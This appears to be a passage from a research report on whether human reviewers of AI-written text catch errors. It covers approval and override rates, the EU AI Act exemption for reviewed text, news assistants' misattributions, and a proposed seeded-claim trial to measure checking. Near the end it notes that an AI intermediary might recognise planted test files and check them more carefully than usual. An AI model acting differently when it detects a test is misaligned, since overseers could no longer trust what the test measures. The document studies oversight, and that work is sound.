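Reviewers may also lose the skills they need. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors in Poland who had started using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. The doctors found a precancerous growth in 28.4% of colonoscopies before AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of those they performed without AI afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload may explain part of the fall.

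The broadest evidence comes from *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Combining them tended to help when the people were more accurate than the AI and to hurt when the AI was more accurate. This suggests that a human reviewer does not always add safety, because a reviewer who is less accurate than the system may replace correct statements with wrong ones.

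But the council's editor needs knowledge that the AI lacks or evidence that it didn't use; she doesn't need to be a better writer. Results were also better for creating content than for making decisions, though only a small share of the experiments involved creating content. Drafting a notice is more like creating content, while approving it is more like making a decision.

### What approval and override rates reveal

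Some of the best data on how people approve AI actions in everyday use come from programmers. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can ask its user for permission before it edits a file or runs a command. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users approved 93% of these requests, and warned that people pay less attention as they get more of them. The figure doesn't show how many approvals were careless, because most of the requests may have been reasonable.

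People also supervise differently as they gain experience. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for experienced users. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to approve fewer individual actions and intervene when something looks wrong. This is sensible for code, where a failed test can alert the user to a mistake. It would work less well for public notices, where no error message flags a false statement about repairs.

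An override rate is the share of AI outputs that reviewers change or reject. A very low rate suggests that review is mostly a formality. Poland used software to sort unemployed people into three groups that determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the result but did so in only 0.58% of cases, according to research by the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group. The foundation reported that clerks lacked time and worried about how their supervisors would react, so many lacked the ability to act that Gaube and colleagues describe.

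The time that reviewers spend on each case can be even more revealing than the override rate. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had used software to help reject more than 300,000 payment claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, which is too short to read a patient's file. Cigna disputed the report's account of its process.

To interpret an override rate, you need to know how often the AI is wrong. Suppose a council's system writes 1,000 notices a year and 50 contain a factual error. If editors change 20 notices, they corrected at most 40% of the errors, and if all 20 changes were to tone or punctuation, they corrected none. If the Polish software had put 5% of people in the wrong group, clerks could have corrected at most about 12% of its mistakes. A low override rate is therefore reassuring only if errors are rare, and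 even a high rate doesn't show that reviewers are correcting the errors.

### When review improves results

Software that scores the risk to each child helps child protection workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. A technical fault made the software display some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

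These workers had their own information, including what the caller had told them, so their judgement didn't depend entirely on the score. The council's editor would be in a similar position if she had the spreadsheet or had spoken to the housing team, but in a much weaker one if she asked another AI system whether the draft looked right.

Outsiders can also review a statement after publication. In 2025 the consultancy Deloitte wrote a report for the Australian government that contained references to nonexistent works and an invented quotation from a court judgment. Neither Deloitte nor the department caught the errors before publication. Chris Rudge, a University of Sydney academic who knew the field, noticed the false references. The department published a corrected version, which disclosed the use of AI, and Deloitte agreed to a partial refund. Like invented court citations, the references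 were easy to look up, unlike most figures in a council's notice.

### The European Union's exemption for reviewed text

European law now gives publishers a reason to say that a person has reviewed their AI-written text. Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act requires organisations to disclose when AI has generated or manipulated text they publish to inform people about matters of public interest. They are exempt if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. A council in the EU could publish the notice about repairs without a label if its editor had reviewed it and the council took editorial responsibility.

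The duty has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Commission published its *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) on 20 July. They aren't binding, but according to Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), they are meant to shape how national authorities enforce the rules. Standard editing, such as the Commission's example of correcting spelling and grammar, is also exempt. Before the duty took effect, lawmakers were planning to give AI companies more time to meet a separate requirement to make their systems' output detectable by machines. According to Greenberg Traurig (2026), a law firm, the extra time didn't apply to the rest of Article 50.

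It is less clear how much review is enough. Greenberg Traurig read the draft guidelines as requiring "genuine, substantive editorial oversight", so that merely having someone "check" the text would not earn the exemption. Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act* (2026) reports that the Commission and the EU's AI Board have accepted a voluntary code of practice as an adequate way to show compliance. But the code requires little evidence that anybody reviewed a particular text. News organisations and other media providers that already follow editorial standards can rely on their existing procedures. Other signatories must name whoever holds editorial responsibility, publish contact details and describe the staff and procedures they use for review, but they don't have to document each review.

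An inspector could therefore confirm that the council had an editor and a procedure, but might not be able to tell whether the editor spent ten minutes or two seconds on the notice about repairs. Recording every review would take time, and might only add another formality for editors to complete. Asking the editor where a few randomly chosen figures came from would take less work.

The exemption does more to identify who is responsible for a text than to make the text accurate. A reader who doubts the notice has someone to contact, and that person can't easily blame the software after accepting responsibility for the text. This gives the council a reason to take review seriously, as long as readers or regulators sometimes follow up. An AI label would do less, since according to the code, labels are meant to inform people about a text's origin, not its trustworthiness.

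An unlabelled article may still have been written with AI, because a publisher that reviews everything could use AI for every article without having to say so. Some experiments suggest that people trust text less when they know that AI helped to write it. If so, publishers have a commercial reason to use the exemption rather than label their articles.

### AI assistants that retell the news

Even if an editor removes every error from a news story, many people will never see the version she approved. They will get the story from an AI chatbot, which writes a new version for each reader that no editor sees first. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) cites a survey in which 10% of respondents used AI chatbots for news.

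The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC ran the largest test of AI assistants' answers about the news. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries judged more than 3,000 answers from four assistants and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them, according to the EBU's *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025). Including minor problems, 81% of the answers had at least one, according to ASIS, an association of security professionals.

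Sourcing was the most common significant problem, affecting 31% of answers. Some answers credited a broadcaster with a false claim that it had never made. The full report by the EBU and BBC shows that Google's Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, while each of the other assistants had them in fewer than 25%. The overall rate of 45% is therefore a poor guide to any particular assistant.

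A false attribution is worse than a missing one for anyone trying to check a claim. If an assistant wrongly credits a statement to the BBC, the claim appears to have a respected, traceable source until someone opens the original article. Readers who don't open it may blame the BBC for the assistant's mistake.

These answers date from 2025, and assistants have been improving quickly. In an earlier BBC test, 51% of answers to questions about BBC news had significant problems, compared with 37% in the larger study. The broadcasters also had an interest in the result, since AI assistants compete with them for readers. However, they published their method, and their journalists were well placed to spot errors about their own stories.

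A newer test by the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, was more encouraging. They put 30 questions based on Chinese, Iranian and Russian propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines (Abu-Fadel 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). One question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled. Huo (2026) reports in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* that the chatbots mostly corrected the falsehoods and did better than the search engines. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than the chatbots.

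NPR tested whether an assistant would reject a false story, while the EBU and BBC tested whether it would report a true one accurately, so the NPR result doesn't replace the 45% figure. An assistant could do well on NPR's test by finding published articles that debunk the story, and still get a date wrong or name the wrong source when summarising an ordinary news report.

Luis Jiménez of the EBU told an event in July 2026 that AI companies hide bylines and editorial principles from audiences by placing themselves between newsrooms and readers. The editor's corrections may be hidden in the same way. If the council corrected the figure in "92% of damp homes" a day after publication, anyone who went back to the notice would see the change. Someone who had asked an assistant on the first day would learn of it only if they asked again and the assistant used the corrected page.

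## How a loss of mutual checking could be measured

Rising numbers of complaints and less informative cover letters are indirect evidence about checking. The scheme described here is a new proposal for measuring it directly. No institution has tried all of it, but its parts come from tax audits, benefit statistics, undercover tests and research on AI judges.

### What to count

Most of the measures need a random sample of the claims an institution receives. Some also need false claims planted with the institution's consent (seeded claims) and true claims planted for comparison.

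| Measure | Numerator | Denominator |
|---|---|---|
| Mediated share | Claims that an AI system wrote, reworded or summarised before they reached the person deciding | All sampled claims |
| Traceability | Claims that a named principal confirms having authorised | All sampled claims |
| Catch rate | Seeded false claims that staff identify before anyone acts on them | All seeded false claims |
| False-alarm rate (reported with the catch rate) | Planted true claims that staff wrongly reject | All planted true claims |
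| Evidence examined outside a language model | Claims whose evidence a person, an instrument or an ordinary database check examined | All sampled claims |
| Signal value | Pairs in which a reader ranks the stronger claim above the weaker one | All pairs of one strong and one weak claim |
| Overlap of checkers' errors | False claims that both checkers miss, minus the number expected if their errors were independent | The number both would miss if their errors were identical, minus the same expected number |
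| Time to correction | Accepted false claims that the institution corrects within 90 days | All accepted false claims that an audit finds |
| Consequence rate | Exposed false claims that cost the person or organisation responsible something | All exposed false claims |

The false-alarm rate, the share of true claims that staff wrongly reject, shows whether staff have become worse judges or merely less suspicious. If it falls from 19% to 4% while the catch rate falls from 62% to 47%, more lies get through, but staff distinguish true claims from false ones as well as before.

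To measure traceability, staff can telephone the people named on a sample of claims, read out the important sentence and ask whether they authorised it. If 120 out of 200 confirm, 10 deny it and 70 never reply, traceability is 60% by the strict definition, but could be as high as 95% if everyone who didn't reply had authorised the sentence. The institution should publish both figures.

A traceable claim may still have no evidence behind it, as when a manager signs a letter about a wall that nobody inspected. Caputo makes a similar distinction for government decisions, between understanding the reasons for a decision and identifying who is responsible for it. The scheme therefore also counts claims whose evidence was examined by something other than a language model. American tax returns suggest how much outside evidence can matter. According to Johnson's *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could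 Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts*, taxpayers report wages with 99% accuracy when employers also report them to the tax authority. Where the authority receives little or no such information, the misreporting rate is about 55%. Employers also withhold tax from wages, so their reports don't explain the whole difference.

Measuring signal value does not require anyone to lie. A surveyor could inspect 20 flats with serious damp and 20 with minor stains, and staff would then rank the 40 tenants' letters by urgency. Pairing each letter about serious damp with each letter about minor stains gives 400 pairs. If staff ranked the more serious case higher in only half of the pairs, they would be doing no better than guessing.

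To measure the overlap, two checkers examine the same false claims. Suppose each misses 10 out of 100, as in the earlier example. If their errors were independent, they would both miss the same claim once on average. If they both miss the same four claims, the overlap is (4 − 1)/(10 − 1), or 0.33. When two checkers miss the same number of claims, as here, the overlap equals the correlation between their misses.

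*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured this correlation for nine AI models from seven families. The models judged how the sentences in a pair relate, such as whether one contradicts the other, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391. A standard formula, k/(1 + (k − 1)r), converts k judges with an average correlation of r into an equivalent number of independent votes. Here it gives 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would be expected to produce less than one such item. The panel included GPT-4o and other models that are now old, so an institution would need to repeat the test with its own checkers.

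An average correlation can also hide the cases where another opinion would help most. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) argues that Kohli's measure isn't designed to detect a check whose value is concentrated in a small set of cases, so it helps to report the overlap separately for close decisions. Estimating a correlation near zero to within 0.05 either way takes about 1,500 false claims, but having software read test claims takes little effort, and no one has to act on them.

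Time to correction uses a fixed period because an average would leave out the errors that nobody ever corrects.

The consequence rate is the hardest measure to find in existing records. The closest figure comes from Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which overpaid an estimated £9.9 billion in benefits in 2025-26 and recovered about £1.2 billion, or 12% (*Fraud and error in the benefit system*, 2026). This is a rough guide at best, because some of the overpayments were officials' mistakes and some of the recoveries probably relate to earlier years. Repayment is also a weak deterrent, because in the inspection game a liar who only has to repay the money loses nothing by trying.

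### Random audits and undercover tests

An institution can't learn how many false claims it misses by counting the ones it catches. Tax and benefit agencies estimate the number they miss by examining a random sample of claims much more thoroughly than usual.

For its latest estimates, DWP had specially trained staff review 13,043 randomly selected claims, about 0.05% of those in payment. According to DWP's *Background Information and Methodology Note* (2026), the staff first compared the official records, then interviewed claimants, mostly by telephone. Unlike prosecution figures, this sample includes fraud that nobody had suspected. DWP estimated that 3.2% of its benefit spending was overpaid, including 2.2% of spending overpaid because of fraud.

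These estimates depend on how the department treats unclear cases. It counts a case as fraud if it suspects intent, a much lower standard than a criminal court uses. It also assumes fraud when a claim ends after the claimant doesn't supply requested evidence. When it began removing this label from Universal Credit claimants who later returned with the evidence, its fraud estimate for the previous year fell by £130 million. An audit of claims made through AI intermediaries would need similar rules, because an assistant might fail to respond to an interview request even though its user was honest.

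Targeted checks find more fraud than random checks for the same effort, but random checks are needed to measure how much more. *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error*, from the UK's National Audit Office, reports that the Department for Work and Pensions found one of its machine-learning models about three times as effective at identifying fraud risk as a randomised control group.

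Examiners miss things even in thorough audits. The American tax authority, the IRS, adjusts its audit results for what its examiners failed to find. This nearly doubles its estimate of the tax that individuals underreport, from $145 billion to $278 billion a year, according to *Tax Gap* (2024) by GAO, which audits the US government for Congress. The IRS had not analysed why its examiners missed so much. Britain's tax authority makes a similar adjustment. For business taxpayers, the central estimate in HMRC's *Non-detection multipliers for measuring tax gaps* (2020) is that underreporting is 1.9 times what random audits found. Australia's tax office still applies such factors, according to ATO's *Ensuring complete gap estimates*. Seeded claims need no such adjustment, because the people who planted them know which ones are false.

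Businesses already do something similar when they hire mystery shoppers, who pose as customers to test the service. GAO has used this method to test American health insurance subsidies. For *Patient Protection and Affordable Care Act* (2025), its investigators invented 20 people and applied for subsidised insurance on their behalf, sometimes directly through the government's website and sometimes with outside help. The government approved all four applications from October 2024, even though GAO never sent the documents the government had requested for some of them. In September 2025, 18 of the 20 invented people still had insurance.

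GAO warns that these results can't be generalised to everyone with this insurance. The test used only twenty applications, and nobody knows whether real fraudsters apply the way the test applicants did. It also included no comparable honest applicants, so it can't show whether stricter checks would have turned away people who qualified.

GAO let the insurance start, so it could see whether later checks would catch the invented people. The subsidies for the 18 who remained covered cost the government more than $10,000 a month. A trial that withdraws its seeded claims before any decision avoids such costs, but it can't measure how long false claims take to be corrected. Measuring that requires an audit of genuine claims.

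### A trial with forty offices

Suppose 40 local housing offices that handle damp complaints agree to a trial. Researchers randomly assign 20 to work with unmediated files and 20 to work with mediated ones.

In the unmediated offices, staff read the tenant's own message and the original records. In the mediated offices, an AI assistant turns the message into a letter, and the landlord's system condenses the letter and the records into a summary, though staff can still open the originals. Each office handles its genuine damp complaints the same way, because staff who saw summaries only in test files would soon recognise the tests. Some genuine tenants will use AI whichever office they write to, which could make the difference between the two groups smaller.

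The researchers write 200 false claims and use each one twice, once in each kind of office. Over six months, every office receives ten false claims and ten true ones. Each false claim comes with evidence that could expose it. For example, a tenant writes "damp since March", but the repair log shows a dry moisture reading for the same wall in April. A contractor claims to have fixed a leak, but a later photograph shows it still dripping. If an office also handles 500 genuine complaints in that time, the seeded false claims make up about 2% of the total, which is closer to ordinary work than experiments in which 30% of the answers are wrong.

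The trial needs safeguards for staff and tenants:

- The landlord consents in writing. Staff know that a trial is under way and that the results won't affect their jobs, but they don't know which files are tests.
- The files use invented people and empty flats, so no real tenant or contractor faces a false accusation.
- A coordinator outside the office keeps the list of seeds and withdraws each one once staff have recorded what they propose to do, before anybody makes a decision. No money changes hands and no repair team goes out.
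- If staff book an inspection of a test flat, the coordinator cancels the visit and sends them the findings that a surveyor would have made.
- Either the landlord or the coordinator can stop the trial, for example if the extra files delay urgent repairs.

A false claim counts as caught if staff record what is wrong with it before the coordinator withdraws it. Suppose the unmediated offices catch 124 out of 200, or 62%, and the mediated offices catch 94 out of 200, or 47%. The calculation then goes as follows:

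1. The difference is 62 − 47 = 15 percentage points.
2. Each catch rate has a variance of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the rate and n is the number of claims. This gives 0.62 × 0.38/200 = 0.00118 for the unmediated offices and 0.47 × 0.53/200 = 0.00125 for the mediated ones.
3. The variances add up to about 0.00242. The square root is 0.049, so the standard error of the difference is 4.9 points.
4. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, which is 9.6 points. The interval therefore runs from about 5 to 25 points.
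5. Steps 2 to 4 treat all the claims as independent, but the same few people handle every claim in an office. Suppose the correlation between results in the same office is 0.05. With ten claims per office, the variance must be multiplied by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.05 = 1.45.
6. The standard error grows by the square root of 1.45, or 1.20, to 5.9 points. The interval now extends 11.6 points either way, from about 3 to 27.

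Step 5 uses the same reasoning as Kohli's formula for AI judges. Because results within an office are correlated, 200 claims provide only as much information as 138 independent ones. If the correlation were above about 0.16, the interval would include zero, and the trial couldn't rule out that the difference was due to chance.

The trial is slightly too small. If mediation reduced the catch rate by 15 points, the trial would detect the drop only about 72% of the time. With 25 offices of each kind, that rises to about 80%. Recruiting more offices would help more than sending more claims to each one, because doubling the number of offices doubles the information, while doubling the claims per office increases it by only about half.

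### Whether people can't check or don't

If the catch rate falls by 15 percentage points, mediation may have made false claims harder to expose, or staff may be checking less carefully. Researchers can tell these apart by giving the same files to skilled people who have a good reason to check them.

The trial produces 800 files, half of them false. Ten experienced surveyors and caseworkers could spend 40 hours each checking them, an average of half an hour per file. They would earn a bonus for every correct verdict and lose some of it for every wrong one, so rejecting everything wouldn't pay. They could open the originals, ask for records and phone the people involved, played by members of the research team. Different checkers would get the mediated and unmediated versions of a claim.

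Ordinary staff caught 62% of the unmediated false claims and 47% of the mediated ones. The skilled checkers' results would help to explain the difference:

| Skilled checkers catch, without mediation | Skilled checkers catch, with mediation | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 85% | Staff could have caught the extra false claims but didn't look hard enough |
| 85% | 70% | Mediation made false claims harder to expose |
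| 85% | 78% | Both, in roughly equal parts |
| 75% | 85% | Mediation made checking easier, but ordinary staff didn't take advantage of it |

The measured loss depends on how much time checkers have. If skilled checkers need an hour per claim to catch 85% of false claims made through AI intermediaries, where half an hour used to be enough, people can still check the claims, but doing so takes twice as long. Repeating the test with different time limits would show how much of the loss more staff could repair.

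HMRC says audits miss errors because of less experienced auditors, uncooperative taxpayers and a lack of outside data. Using skilled checkers largely removes the first cause. If they also miss errors, the researchers can look for missing evidence, such as the April reading being left out of a summary, or for a lack of cooperation, such as an assistant that won't let anyone speak to the tenant.

HMRC considered having experts review its auditors' cases but rejected the idea because it would be slow and expensive, and the experts might miss things too. It also tried a statistical method that estimates what the best auditor would have found in each case, but the method needs at least 15 similar cases per auditor, and HMRC had too few. A seeded trial avoids both problems because the experts work on a fixed set of files and the researchers already know the right answers.

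### When offices choose for themselves

Most institutions will adopt AI without running a trial first, but researchers can still get some evidence of its effect by comparing offices that adopt it at different times. Suppose the catch rate falls from 60% to 48% in offices that start using AI summaries this year, and from 61% to 55% in offices that haven't started. The adopters' rate fell by 12 points and the others' by 6, so the summaries may account for the remaining 6 points.

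This comparison assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the summaries. That is doubtful because an office may adopt AI when it is already struggling, as some of the public bodies in Schmitz and colleagues' dataset did when demand surged. Checking might have got worse in those offices anyway. But well-run offices might adopt new software first, which would make AI look better than it is.

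Random assignment removes this problem and is often possible even when the landlord has already decided to buy the software. A landlord that can't install it everywhere at once can draw lots for the order in which offices get it. The offices still waiting then serve as a fair comparison, and every office eventually gets the software.

A study of staggered adoption has one advantage over a six-month trial because it can follow offices for years. If staff gradually lose the habit of opening the originals, or the skill to interpret them, a short trial may end before the damage appears.

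### What could distort the results

The trial doesn't need software that detects AI-written text, because the researchers know which files are mediated. Measuring the mediated share of genuine claims is harder. Detectors now handle the clearest cases very well. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon detected 97% of fully AI-generated texts and wrongly flagged only one of 9,687 human texts. But when a person supplied the ideas and AI supplied the wording, six leading models recognised the AI wording only 77% to 81% of the time. A letter that an assistant writes from a tenant's description of the damp in her home belongs in this harder group.

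Results for commercial detectors vary even more. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) tested two of them on abstracts of academic papers. The detectors flagged between 38% and 80% of abstracts that AI had only refined, depending on the detector and the period. They flagged fewer than 4% of AI-produced abstracts that another program had rewritten to seem more human. A count based on such detectors would include many people who used AI to improve their own writing and miss most of those who disguised AI-produced text.

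Even a small role for detectors can make estimates of the share of complaints that are AI-mediated very uncertain. Suppose a detector flags 30% of complaints and never flags one that a person wrote alone. The true share is 37.5% if the detector recognises 80% of AI-mediated complaints, but 79% if it recognises only 38% of them.

Changing the detector could also create a false trend. *Style as a Confound* (2026) compared 135,389 documents before and after professional editing, which raised some detectors' scores and lowered others'. Two detectors tested in *Humanized but Still True?* (2026) were barely better than chance at telling human originals from versions restyled by AI. A more reliable method would be to ask a random sample of people how they wrote their complaints and, with their permission, check their assistants' logs.

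The mix of claims can change too. DWP warns that its overall overpayment rate can change even if the rate for each benefit stays the same. Universal Credit, with 8.5% overpaid, is a growing share of spending, while the rate for the State Pension is only 0.2%. The same could happen with damp complaints. Suppose staff catch 80% of false dates, which they can compare with a repair log, but only 30% of false statements about causes. If the two are equally common, staff catch 55% overall. If false statements about causes rise to 80% of the total, staff catch only 40% overall, even though they check each kind as well as before. Institutions should therefore publish a catch rate for each type of claim and combine the rates using the same weights every year.

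AI might well change the mix of claims, because it helps most with those that used to require difficult paperwork. Schmitz and colleagues expect claims to surge most in services where complicated forms have discouraged people from seeking valuable payments.

An AI intermediary might also recognise a test and check it more carefully than usual. If one model wrote all the false claims, the intermediary could recognise them by their style. In Desai and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon correctly named the company behind 98% of texts generated by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. Test files may also contain other oddities, such as a tenant with no history of paying rent. The researchers could reduce both problems by taking real closed complaints, with the tenants' permission, and changing the names and one important fact.

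They should also test whether staff and the AI system can tell planted files from genuine ones. At the end of the trial, they could show them 100 files, half of them planted, and ask which were planted. If staff or the AI system get far more than 50 right, they can recognise planted files, so the measured catch rate is probably too high. They could also compare that rate with the results of an audit of genuine complaints. If staff catch 62% of planted false claims but only 40% of the genuine false claims that auditors find, the planted ones were probably too easy.

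### From offices to a society

Offices that volunteer for a trial probably keep better records than those that refuse, so the results may overstate how well the others would do. A regulator could reduce this bias by choosing offices at random and requiring them to take part.

If all 20 mediated offices use the same AI system, the trial tests only that system, however many claims they handle. Using each of four systems in five offices would show whether the results depend on the system, although five offices are too few to measure any one system precisely.

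A trial also keeps the number and type of false claims fixed, while people in a society respond to their chances of being caught. The trial can supply a catch rate for the inspection game, but measuring how people respond would require repeated random audits.

A yearly national survey could extend the results beyond housing. Auditors could examine 2,000 randomly chosen claims in each of several areas, such as housing, insurance, job applications and public consultations. If 5% of accepted claims in one area were false, a sample of that size would estimate the share to within about one percentage point. DWP reviews a small fraction of its claims, which shows that such a survey doesn't have to cover much of the country's paperwork. But auditors can't draw a random sample of private messages between friends or neighbours, so the survey would leave out much of ordinary life.

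The survey would need a publisher that can't easily postpone it. The IRS was due to update its estimates of unpaid tax in autumn 2025, but when Johnson wrote about the update, it was still delayed while the agency's chief executive reviewed the data and methods. Johnson argues that such a review, though there may be good reasons for it, should not delay the scheduled figures. Institutions also need a reason to take part. Caputo's proposal that American courts defer to agencies that have properly audited their AI systems would give them one.

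### Results that would count for and against a loss

Researchers should publish their rules for interpreting the results before they collect them. For example, they might decide that a fall of 5 points in the catch rate is large enough to matter.

| Measure | Would count for a loss | Would count against a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate in ordinary practice | The whole 95% interval for the fall is above 5 points, with no matching fall in false alarms | The whole interval is below 5 points, or the catch rate rises without more false alarms |
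| Skilled checkers' catch rate | It also falls by more than 5 points in the same number of hours | It stays within 5 points or rises |
| Traceability | It falls as the mediated share rises | It holds steady or rises |
| Evidence examined outside a language model | The share falls | The share holds steady or rises |
| Signal value | It moves towards 50% | It holds steady or rises |
| Overlap of checkers' errors | It rises as institutions replace people with AI checkers | It stays low |
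| Time to correction and consequence rate | Institutions correct fewer errors within 90 days, or fewer exposed false claims bring a consequence | Both hold steady or improve |

By these rules, the interval of 3 to 27 points in the example would show that the catch rate had fallen, but not that it had fallen by more than 5 points. The researchers would need a larger trial before counting the fall as a loss, and an even larger one to rule a loss out. With 20 offices of each kind, the interval would run from about −12 to +12 points even if both kinds had the same catch rate. Ruling out a fall of 5 points would take about 110 offices of each kind.

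The measures may well diverge. If ordinary staff catch fewer false claims while skilled checkers catch as many as before, people have stopped checking things they could still find out. This would be evidence against the fear that nobody could discover the truth, but the extra errors would still harm tenants and landlords. If catch rates hold steady while traceability falls, people could still establish whether the wall was damp in March but would find it harder to hold anyone responsible for a false answer.
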